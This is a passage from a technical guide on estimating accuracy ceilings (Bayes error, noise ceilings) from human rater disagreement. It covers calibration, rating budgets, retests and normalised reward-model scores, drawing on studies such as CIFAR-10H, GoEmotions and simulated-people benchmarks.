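With a = 0.75, a pair that splits 2–1 has an expected smaller share of 30.1%, close to the plug-in value of 33.3%. A pair that splits 3–0 has an expected smaller share of 15.7%, while the plug-in value is zero. The correction therefore comes from the unanimous pairs, because three raters often agree by chance on a contested pair.

The estimate of 77.8% is still more than two points too high, because the vote shares in the invented dataset form separate clusters rather than following a beta distribution. Collecting five votes per pair doesn't fix this, since the best-fitting beta distribution then gives 77.9%. For 1,000 pairs, that distribution predicts 397 splits of 5–0, 312 of 4–1 and 291 of 3–2, close to the true averages of 400, 298 and 302, so a standard test of fit would usually miss the poor fit.

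An analyst should therefore fit several forms and compare the ceilings. Two simple alternatives match the expected five-vote splits exactly, yet they give ceilings more than five points apart:

| Assumed vote shares | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 57% of pairs at 92:8, the rest evenly split | 73.8% |
| Beta distribution | 77.9% |
| 25% of pairs unanimous, the rest at 72:28 | 79.2% |

An analyst with only these votes could narrow the ceiling to roughly 74% to 79%. Resampling the pairs would show how much the estimate varies by chance, but not how much it depends on the assumed form.

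The choice of method also matters on real data. In the GoEmotions dataset, about 3.4 raters per Reddit comment chose from 27 emotions and a neutral label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and estimates the average Bayes error in three ways. The plug-in estimate is 2.7%, a beta-binomial fit gives 3.7%, and NSB, a method designed to estimate uncertainty from few observations, gives 11.2%.

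### When the votes belong to a different task

All these methods assume that the votes come from the same population, under the same conditions, as the labels used to score the model. CIFAR-10H shows what can happen when they do not. It contains votes from about 50 people on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which belong to ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Ishida and colleagues divided the classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artefacts, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the errors of several image classifiers.

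In all four cases, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower error than the estimated minimum. No classifier should do this except by chance. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had learned the test images, since some also appear in the training data, so they tested the network on the dataset with the duplicates removed and on a newly collected set of images. Its error rose, especially on the new images, but stayed below the estimated minimum.

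Their explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different tasks. The original CIFAR-10 labels came from searching the internet for full-size photographs of each class. The CIFAR-10H raters saw those photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which made them harder to recognise. The raters therefore disagreed more, and their disagreement overstated the uncertainty in the original labels.

Ishida and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes. Its error then equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum. The estimate was therefore reasonable for predicting how people label the shrunken images, but not for predicting the original labels.

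They avoided the mismatch in a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST-H, for which they collected several votes on each small greyscale picture of clothing. A neural network had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn from these votes, and the estimated minimum was 3.48%. The plug-in bias makes the estimated minimum too low, so the network may be even closer to the true limit.

### Correcting distorted vote shares

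If every item also has one label from the right task, an analyst can use those labels to correct the distorted vote shares. An obvious goal is calibration, which means that 70% of the items with a corrected share of 70% for A are labeled A.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated vote shares can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose half the items always get the label A and the other half always get B, so a perfect predictor is never wrong. If we assign every item a 50% vote share for A, the shares are perfectly calibrated, because half the labels are A. But the estimated Bayes error is 50%, while the true value is zero.

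Even perfectly calibrated shares can overstate the Bayes error. Calibration only requires the shares to be right on average across items with the same stated share, and those items can lean in opposite directions. Pooling such items can only raise the Bayes error. Calibrated shares therefore give the accuracy ceiling for a predictor that knows only each item's stated share, which may be well below the ceiling for one that sees the item.

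Ishida and colleagues used peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to estimate the Bayes error in predicting which papers were accepted. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. Their estimate was between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This limit applies to predicting a decision from the average score. A predictor that also used the paper and the discussion among reviewers might do better.

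Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which preserves the order of the items:

1. Sort the items by their distorted vote shares.
2. Write down the one correct-task label of each item, as 1 for A and 0 for B.
3. Find the sequence of values that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from these labels.
4. Use these values as the vote shares, and average the smaller of each value and one minus it.

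If five sorted items have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 0.2. Five items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same steps apply to thousands.

The method requires the distorted shares to rank the items correctly, so that an item with a higher true share for A also has a higher distorted share. It also requires each item to have a label drawn from the target population under the right conditions. If both requirements are met, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows, although in the worst case halving the estimation error takes eight times as many items. If the distorted shares come from only m votes each, the guaranteed error bound includes an additional term proportional to 1/√m, which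 does not shrink as items are added.

Suppose a developer has 20 votes per pair from paid raters and one vote per pair from the chatbot's users. If the paid raters differ from the users only in being less decisive, so that a 95:5 pair becomes 80:20 and a 75:25 pair becomes 65:35, the pairs stay in the same order and isotonic calibration can recover the users' ceiling. The guarantee no longer applies if the two groups prefer different responses on some pairs, because the order is then wrong. The order may also be wrong in CIFAR-10H, because shrinking probably obscures some photographs more than others.

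In simulations with 10,000 items, isotonic calibration worked well even with few votes per item. Beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, did poorly even though its formula matched the simulated distortion exactly. When the distortion made raters look less certain than they should be, the uncorrected estimate got worse with more votes, probably because the plug-in bias had cancelled part of the distortion when there were few votes.

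Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so Ushio and colleagues compared the methods with a test called FeeBee. The test replaces a fraction ρ of the labels with coin tosses, which changes the Bayes error by a known formula:

new Bayes error = ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) × old Bayes error.

The old Bayes error lies between zero and the error of the best existing model, so the new one must lie in a range that narrows as ρ increases. FeeBee penalises an estimator for estimates outside that range. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the datasets. On the clothing pictures, the average penalty was 0.24 percentage points for isotonic calibration and 8.8 for beta calibration. A low penalty is only partial evidence of accuracy, because an estimate can be wrong and still lie within the range.

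### Ceilings for rare answers and rankings

When one answer is rare, accuracy is a poor measure. If 2% of comments are toxic, a model that labels every comment harmless is 98% accurate. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore extends the method to two other measures. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates on the two classes, so it is 50% for the model that labels everything harmless. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks the items.

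If p and q are the vote shares for A on two items drawn at random, and θ is the overall proportion of votes for A, the highest possible AUC is

1 − (average of the smaller of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p)) / (2θ(1 − θ)).

In the invented dataset, this comes to 0.856 if A and B are the popular answer equally often. A predictor that only names the popular answer reaches 0.755, because it cannot rank a 95:5 pair above a 75:25 pair. When the vote shares are distorted, isotonic calibration can also be used here, with the same two requirements. In a simulation with 10,000 items, the calibrated estimates of both measures were close to the true values, while the uncalibrated estimates were far from them.

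### More than two options

With more than two options, the best predictor picks the most popular one, and the Bayes error is the average of one minus that option's vote share. The plug-in bias can be much larger than for two-way choices. If seven options are equally popular, no predictor can be right more than 14.3% of the time, but with three votes the most common answer has an average observed share of 46.9%.

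*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* handles this case with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which extend the beta distribution to several options. A mixture can represent a dataset in which votes are nearly unanimous on some items and split on others. In a simulation with seven options, three votes per item and a true Bayes error of 26.1%, the plug-in estimate was 7.2 points too low on average, and its 95% confidence interval excluded the true value in all 100 simulated datasets. NSB was 6.4 points too high. The fitted mixture was only 0.1 points too high, but the test was easy because the simulated vote shares came from the family of distributions that the method assumes.

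On GoEmotions, with the labels combined into seven groups, the estimated Bayes error was 25.8% by the plug-in method, 37.9% by the fitted mixture and 39.1% by NSB. A publicly available classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it seems to have 13 points of room for improvement by the plug-in estimate and none by the NSB estimate. There are too few votes per comment to tell which estimate is right.

Cover and Hart's formula still gives bounds on the ceiling from the agreement rate, without any assumption about the distribution. If raters choose between four options and two raters agree half the time, the ceiling is between 50% and 68.3%. The guarantee for isotonic calibration, however, covers only choices between two options.

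### Estimates from features

Many datasets have only one vote per item, so the analyst cannot measure disagreement on any single item and must compare similar items instead. Renggli and colleagues built a tool called Snoopy that does this to judge whether a target accuracy is realistic before a developer pays for training. It uses a pretrained model to convert each item into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. It then measures how often an item's label differs from its nearest neighbour's and applies Cover and Hart's formula to estimate the Bayes error. Snoopy repeats this with many embeddings and keeps the lowest estimate.

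The formula gives the optimistic end of the range, so even with unlimited data and perfect embeddings, Snoopy would estimate a ceiling of 81.6% for the invented dataset rather than 75.5%. Limited data lower the estimate, because the nearest neighbour may be quite a different item with a different vote share. The two errors may partly cancel.

The result also depends on the features. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, used a similar method to estimate how well an eavesdropper could guess which web page someone was visiting from the size and timing of encrypted data. He stresses that the limit holds only for an eavesdropper who uses the same features, and that better features could lower the error. Similarly, a ceiling estimated from the lengths of two chatbot responses would not apply to a reward model that reads the text.

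## Collecting enough ratings, including slow and repeated judgments

Collecting more ratings per item makes every estimate of a ceiling more precise, but it raises the ceiling only for some prediction targets. In the invented dataset, the ceiling for predicting one random rater is 75.5% whether each pair has two votes or two hundred, because extra votes do not make the next rater more predictable. The ceiling for predicting an average rating rises as more ratings are averaged, because the errors of different raters partly cancel.

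### How the ceiling on an average rises

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to judge from photographs how safe a street feels and suggest reassuring walking routes. To test it in Huddersfield, England, they asked people to imagine standing in photographed streets and rate how safe they would feel, from 1 to 5. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs, or about 7.4 per photograph. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

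The system's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the mean ratings. The split-half method gave a reliability of 0.525 and, by their calculation, a ceiling of 0.737. (The square root of 0.525 is actually 0.725, but the difference is too small to matter here.) They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the ceiling for other numbers of ratings. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the ceiling for the mean of k ratings is

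√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)),

and ρ was about 0.13 in this study.

| Ratings per photograph | Ceiling | Expected correlation of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.13 |
| 7.4 | 0.737 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.31 |

The last column assumes that the system's correlation with the true scores is 0.262/0.737, or 0.36. Its correlation with the mean ratings rises in proportion to the ceiling, so twenty ratings per photograph would make the system look better even with the same predictions. The value for one rating fits the correlation of 0.125 that Parkinson and colleagues found between the predictions and individual ratings.

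Each additional rating helps less than the one before. By the same formula, a ceiling of 0.90 takes about 28 ratings per photograph, and 0.95 takes about 60. Less noisy judgments need fewer ratings. In Kolling and colleagues' study of word meanings, a single rating had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.40, and eight ratings were enough for ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92.

The ceilings for the street photographs are probably a little too low. Everyone saw the same 16 "anchor" photographs, which have about 64 ratings each, while the other 478 average about 5.5. The reliability of 0.525 therefore mostly describes means of five or six ratings, rather than the overall average of 7.4. Using 5.5 in the formula raises the ceilings for one, ten and twenty ratings to about 0.41, 0.82 and 0.89.

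Parkinson and colleagues also tried a second system, which had scored 44% higher than the first on their development benchmark. On the Huddersfield photographs, its predictions correlated at 0.250 with the mean ratings, no better than the first system's. The researchers say this would be expected if the same outside constraint limited both systems. Disagreement among raters cannot be that constraint, because both systems reached only about a third of the ceiling. The two sets of predictions also correlated at only 0.155 with each other, so putting them on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation of about 0.34 with the mean ratings.

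### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Ratings cost money, so more raters per item usually means fewer items. If the target is one random rater's vote, collecting one vote on each of as many items as possible measures accuracy most precisely. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 votes on pairs from a large pool with the same mix as the invented dataset. The best predictor's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.4 points with one vote on each of 1,000 pairs, 1.8 points with five votes on each of 200, and 2.9 points with twenty votes on each of 50. Extra votes on a pair reduce only the uncertainty about that pair, and a small sample of pairs may be unusually easy or hard.

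Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They wanted to tell a better model from a worse one with as few human responses as possible, rather than to estimate a ceiling. For each simulated item, they drew vote shares from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. The human raters and model A both answered at random according to these shares, so model A imitated the rater population perfectly. Model B used the same shares mixed with random noise. Each item received K responses from the raters and K from each model.

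They varied K from 1 to 500 and the total number of human responses from 100 to 50,000, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each combination. They counted a result as reliable if two equally good models would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time. The datasets were 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries (D3code), and 2,000 tweets about jobs. For the tweets, they used two of the questions raters had answered.

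The best K depended mainly on the metric. Accuracy in this study is how often a model's most common answer to an item matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distribution of answers by adding up the differences between the model's share and the raters' share for each answer. For the case where noise made up 30% of model B's answer probabilities, the table gives the smallest reliable number of human responses and the best K for that number.

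| Dataset | Accuracy: responses needed | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: responses needed | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Larger panels made accuracy worse at telling the models apart because they left fewer items to test, and because taking the most common of K answers removed much of model B's noise. On the toxicity data, with 2,500 human responses and a less noisy model B, model A scored higher than model B in 86% of simulations with one response per comment, 70% with five and 56% with 25.

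*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, concludes that one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common metrics. This advice suits metrics that compare the whole range of opinion, but for accuracy, one or two responses per item were best on four of the five sets of questions.

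Some of the designs in the table would be useless in practice. With total variation, the best design for the toxicity data was 120 responses to each of about eight comments, and for the third jobs question, 240 responses to a single tweet. These designs work in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item and the fitted distribution gives every jobs tweet almost the same vote shares. A real model might fail mainly on sarcastic comments, and a sample of eight might not include any. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of noise, and they could not afford to check their results on newly collected ratings.

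### Many raters on a random subset

One vote per item is efficient for measuring accuracy but provides almost no information about the ceiling. A developer who also needs the ceiling can collect one vote on every item and many votes on a random subset, then estimate it from that subset.

Suppose the developer can collect 4,000 votes on the subset, again from a large pool with the same mix as the invented dataset. The table shows the average leave-one-rater-out bounds for three ways of allocating them.

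| Design | Lower bound | Upper bound | Standard deviation of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 pairs, 5 votes each | 72.9% | 82.0% | 1.0 points |
| 200 pairs, 20 votes each | 75.4% | 78.2% | 1.7 points |
| 40 pairs, 100 votes each | 75.5% | 76.7% | 3.2 points |

More votes per pair narrow the gap between the bounds, but with only 40 pairs both bounds could easily be several points off. Twenty votes on each of 200 pairs is a reasonable compromise. Scoring the model on the same 200 pairs also helps, because an unusually easy sample then raises both the model's score and the bounds.

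The subset has to be random. The 16 anchor photographs in the Huddersfield study have enough ratings for a precise estimate, but Parkinson and colleagues chose them partly because the system was most confident about them, so a ceiling estimated from them might not apply to the other photographs. Choosing the items on which the first two raters disagreed would be worse, because the estimated ceiling would be far too low.

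### Asking the same person twice

A 50:50 vote can mean either that half of the population firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B, or that everyone is undecided. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same people again, but not by collecting a single vote from each person.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give the exact relationship. Let z be the probability that a particular rater chooses A on a given pair. Two different raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of z over all raters. Two answers from the same rater differ with probability 2z(1 − z), averaged over raters. Subtracting gives

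different-rater disagreement − same-rater disagreement = 2 × Var(z).

(Saravanan and colleagues write the right-hand side as τ/2 because they code the two answers as +1 and −1, which quadruples the variance.) The gap is zero if all raters have the same tendency and grows as their tendencies diverge. The table shows three kinds of evenly split pair and the accuracy ceiling for a predictor that knows each rater's tendency.

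| Raters | Different raters disagree | Same rater disagrees | Ceiling if the rater is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half lean 90:10 to A, half 90:10 to B | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A predictor that does not know the rater has a ceiling of 50% in every row. Asking the same rater a question more than once therefore shows how much a personalised predictor could gain, but the ceiling for a single shared answer depends only on p.

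Repeats alone do not show why a rater is inconsistent. If the form allows only A or B, someone who finds both responses equally good has to pick one at random. Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some raters abstain or declare a tie to measure how often this happens. They prove that both repeats and abstentions are needed to distinguish lasting differences between people, random wavering and hidden ties. Since repeats are expensive, they suggest collecting them on a smaller calibration subset. They tested the theory only on synthetic data, and it assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first.

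### What retests have found

*Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) shows how much people can differ in how closely they reproduce their own scores. An instructor and four students scored the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.88). For the least consistent student, the interval was 0.46 to 0.68.

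Consistency also depends on how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. Dropping the weaker preferences is a reasonable way to get clearer labels, but it probably raises the ceiling, so scores on the remaining pairs are not comparable with scores on all pairs.

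*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge some pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Correlations between different raters ranged from 0.445 for judgments of meaning to 0.688 for judgments of form. Together, these results suggest that people differ from one another in lasting ways. But a small average change is weak evidence of consistency, because ratings that mostly fall on one or two points of the scale will change little even if they are mostly noise.

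A person can be consistent on one part of a task but not on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided each text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The sequence of labels stayed much the same but started one step earlier or later, a pattern that a model of independent random errors would miss.

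### Scoring simulations against people's own consistency

The best-known use of a retest as a benchmark is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews and gave each transcript to a language model, which had to answer questions as that person would. Participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later.

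Park and colleagues' simulations matched participants' original answers 68.85% of the time, while participants matched their own answers 81.25% of the time when asked again. They divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

However, normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because self-consistency, like rater-rater agreement, is only a lower bound on the ceiling. If people's answers vary randomly around stable tendencies, a predictor that always gave each person's most likely answer could be right up to √0.8125, or 90%, of the time. The ceiling would then lie between 81.25% and 90%, so the simulations reached between 76% and 85% of it.

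Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants' choices in the two sessions correlated at 0.99, while the simulations' predictions correlated at 0.66 with the original choices. Participants' inconsistency explains almost none of that gap.

Few other researchers can make such comparisons. According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a dataset for simulating individuals, existing public datasets lacked a retest benchmark, and Park and colleagues' data were not public.

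### Memory and changes of mind

People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes them look too consistent. Consider raters who accidentally give the opposite of their real opinion on 5% of votes. Two answers from the same rater then differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of pairs. In reverse, if a fraction D of answers change, the slip rate is

(1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

But if raters remember and repeat half of their first answers, only 4.75% of answers change, and the formula gives a slip rate of 2.4%. In the invented dataset, the estimated ceiling for predicting real opinions would be 76.8% instead of 78.3%.

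Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. If 5% of opinions reverse between the sessions, 13.6% of answers change, and the formula gives a slip rate of 7.3%. That rate is impossible for the 95:5 pairs, because only 5% of votes go to the unpopular answer, but the error is seldom this obvious in real data.

Both problems may affect the study of simulated people. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explained that participants did the tasks twice because people's preferences often change. If someone changed their mind after two weeks, the interview might still have predicted their first answer well, so self-consistency understates the ceiling. On the other hand, people can easily remember having split some money equally, which may be one reason choices in the games were so stable.

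A longer delay between sessions weakens memory of earlier answers but leaves more time for opinions to change. A third session can help separate slips from changes of mind. Slips alone make any two sessions differ equally often, while gradual changes of mind make the first and third sessions differ more than the first and second. Reversing the order of the responses makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory, but any habit of choosing the response on the left will then look like inconsistency.

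*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme that monitors paid raters by showing them the same pair twice instead of comparing their choices with an expert's. This avoids penalising raters whose taste differs from the expert's, but raters who know about the check have an incentive to memorise their answers.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Judgments that take minutes or hours of research, such as deciding whether a politician's claim is true, are expensive to collect. The slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018) include a guess that an expert's careful assessment of one video lecture takes two hours and costs about $100.

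*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether quick judgments could replace most of the slow ones. In one task, people judged numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, they could search the web while judging statements by American politicians and journalists. They gave the probability that each statement was true and tried to be as accurate as possible.

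Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgments of 2,379 numerical questions and 7,974 judgments of 1,769 political statements, mostly from volunteers. People made a fast judgment of each question or statement and could then revise it twice. For the numerical questions they had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. For the political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

They then trained several algorithms to predict slow judgments. To imitate a cheap dataset, they removed about 97% of the slow judgments from the training data and kept the fast ones. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

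| Method | Numerical questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, all slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, about 3% of slow judgments | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Fast judgments were useful. With 3% of the slow judgments, the best algorithm kept about two thirds of its advantage over a constant prediction of 50% on the numerical questions, and about 70% on the political ones. Predicting people's judgments is a different task from knowing the truth. In the last row, a predictor that was always right did worse than one that always said 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong.

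Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. More time improved people's accuracy less than expected, so slow judgments were often similar to fast ones. Most people answered too few questions to reveal lasting differences in skill, and among the more accurate two thirds, the differences in accuracy could have been due to chance. The dataset was also too small for the algorithms to learn from the wording of the questions. When given all the slow judgments, the best algorithm used only other answers to the same question, and not the wording or the person's identity.

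They recommended tasks that need more research, richer answers than a single probability, and many more judgments per person. The algorithms predate today's language models, which might learn far more from the wording, but a better model would not fix the shortage of repeated slow judgments. Only about a third of the numerical judgments were slow. That is roughly 2.6 per question, too few to estimate how much of the remaining error any predictor could remove.

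### Why the ceiling for expensive labels is uncertain

At $100 per judgment, having twenty experts judge each of 200 items would cost $400,000. Having two experts judge each of 100 items would cost only $20,000, but the estimate would be imprecise. If the two experts agreed on 70 of the 100 two-way choices, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from about 61% to 79%. The ceiling for predicting one expert could then be anywhere from 61% to 88%, because it can be higher than the agreement rate.

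Real projects often have even less data. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on software with a visual interface, has annotations from two reviewers for only 32 of the agents' recorded attempts. The reviewers agreed 87.5% of the time on whether an agent checked its work in the interface again. With 32 cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 72% to 95%.

Fast votes alone cannot fill this gap, because they have a different ceiling. More time can raise or lower agreement. If research raises each person's chance of finding the right answer from 60% to 75%, two people working independently will agree 62.5% of the time instead of 52%. But if people with different values use the time to find support for what they already believe, they will agree less. Isotonic calibration could convert fast vote shares into slow ones if every item had one slow label and extra time did not change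 the order of the items. However, research is likely to change that order for claims that sound plausible but are false.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that raters agreed more about the sentiment of tweets when they labelled them closer together in time. Their kappa was 0.98 on tweets that all of them labelled within one minute of each other, 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when it was longer. There was no relationship between how fast raters worked and how often they agreed.

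The raters' standards may have drifted over time, which would lower agreement on tweets they labelled days apart. The later batches, which raters spread over more days because of academic pressure, may also have differed in other ways. But a kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for sentiment judgments, and raters working at the same time can compare answers.

### Discussion between raters

The estimators in the earlier sections assume that raters answer independently. If a second reviewer copied the first reviewer's answer half the time, rater-rater agreement in the invented dataset would rise from 70% to 85%. The estimated range for the ceiling would then be 85% to 92%, although the true value for independent raters is 75.5%.

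Discussion among raters can have the same effect. Suppose three raters discuss each pair until they all adopt the answer that most of them favoured at the start. Their final votes are unanimous, so any estimate based on those votes puts the ceiling at 100%. But three other people might have settled on the other answer, so the true ceiling for predicting such a panel's decision is only 80.0%.

An analyst can avoid this mistake by recording each person's answer before the discussion. *CUA-SWE* measured agreement at that stage. The reviewers' annotations differed in 110 places, and settling the differences changed 17 of the primary reviewer's entries. Agreement measured after the discussion would be a poor guide to how often new reviewers would reach the same conclusions. Even the earlier agreement may be slightly too high, because the second reviewer had seen summaries of previous results and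 some calibration examples.

If the target is the decision a panel reaches after discussion, the whole panel counts as one rater. Estimating the ceiling then requires a second, separate panel to judge a random subset of the same items. In the invented dataset, two panels of three that decide by majority agree on 76.5% of pairs, which puts the ceiling between 76.5% and 86.4%. Each additional panel judgment takes three people's time, and narrowing the range requires at least four panels per item.

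## Reporting reward-model accuracy against its ceiling

Suppose a reward model gives the popular answer on all 400 of the 95:5 pairs in the invented dataset, but on only 210 of the 300 pairs that split 75:25. Against one random rater per pair, its expected accuracy is 71%. A coin toss would score 50% and the best possible predictor 75.5%, so the model has made most of the possible improvement on guessing. The normalised score puts a number on this:

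normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

Here it is 21/25.5, or 82%. A model that guesses has a normalised score of zero, and the best possible predictor has 100%.

Small changes to the calculation give very different results.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct: (71 − 50) / (75.5 − 50) | 82% |
| Chance not subtracted: 71 / 75.5 | 94% |
| Agreement used as the ceiling: 71 / 70.0 | 101% |
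| Agreement as the ceiling, chance subtracted: (71 − 50) / (70.0 − 50) | 105% |
| Ceiling for a majority of three: (71 − 50) / (80.0 − 50) | 70% |

Without subtracting chance, even a coin toss would score 66% of the ceiling. Dividing by rater-rater agreement makes it look as if the model can't improve, although it still picks the answer most raters rejected on 90 pairs. Dividing by the majority-label ceiling understates the model's performance, because its 71% accuracy was measured against single raters, not majority labels.

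Chance is 50% only if both options win equally often. If raters chose the response on the left 60% of the time, a predictor that always answered "left" would score 60%, so 60% would be the fairer baseline.

### An interval for the score, the ceiling and their ratio

With real raters, the accuracy and the ceiling are both estimates, and both depend on which pairs and which raters the analyst happened to get. Suppose 20 raters judge the same 200 pairs, drawn from a large pool with the same mix as the invented dataset. The analyst can use a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty:

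1. Draw 200 of the pairs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 20 of the raters in the same way.
3. Using only the drawn raters' votes on the drawn pairs, calculate the model's accuracy, the two leave-one-rater-out bounds on the ceiling, and the normalised score for each bound.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and find the standard deviation of each result.

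The 95% interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This works better than taking the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, because a typical draw contains only about 13 different raters, which shifts both bounds of the noise ceiling. If a rater appears twice in a draw, the analyst should set both copies aside when calculating the lower bound, because otherwise one copy of the rater's vote helps predict the other.

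For the reward model above, the intervals would be about as follows.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.5% to 74.5% |
| Lower bound on the ceiling | 75.4% | 72% to 79% |
| Upper bound on the ceiling | 78.2% | 76% to 80.5% |
| Normalised score, using the lower bound | 83% | 72% to 94% |
| Normalised score, using the upper bound | 75% | 66% to 83% |

An analyst who doesn't know the vote shares can't tell which bound is closer to the true ceiling, so a cautious report would put the normalised score between 66% and 94%. (A bootstrap would give slightly wider intervals than the table, because drawing pairs and raters separately counts the noise in individual votes about three times.)

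The analyst should use the same draw for the accuracy and the ceiling, because much of the variation then cancels in the ratio. Treating the two as independent would widen the interval based on the lower bound to 65% to 100%.

Real raters, unlike those in the invented dataset, are not interchangeable. Zhu and colleagues recruited two groups of five designers, and in one group the same person belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. A new group without such a person would have had a higher estimated ceiling. If raters' individual rates of agreement with a model have a standard deviation of 5 points, using a panel of five contributes a standard deviation of 2.2 points to the model's accuracy, however many pairs the panel judges. Resampling only the items misses this variation. *DualEval*, for example, tests the stability of its language-model rankings by resampling the questions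 100 times, but keeps the same scores for the responses.

Often each rater judges only some of the pairs. The analyst can then weight each vote by the number of times its pair was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn.

### Accuracy by degree of consensus

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose a second reward model gives the popular answer on every 75:25 pair but misses it on 50 of the 95:5 pairs. It also scores 71%, so its normalised score is 82% too. Most developers would prefer the first model, because the second sometimes rewards a response that 95% of people would reject.

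With five votes per pair, an analyst can tell the models apart by setting one vote aside, grouping the pairs by how the other four split, and scoring the models against the vote set aside. The analyst repeats this for each vote.

| Other four votes | Share of pairs | Ceiling | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 46% | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 3–1 | 36% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| 2–2 | 18% | 60% | 55% | 60% |

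The vote used for scoring should not also help decide which group a pair belongs to. If all five votes decided the group, the ceiling for unanimous pairs would be 98%, because a pair enters that group only when nobody dissents.

### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. Log loss, another name for cross-entropy, takes confidence into account, and lower is better. If a share p of raters choose A and the model gives A a probability of q, the expected log loss on the pair is

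−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

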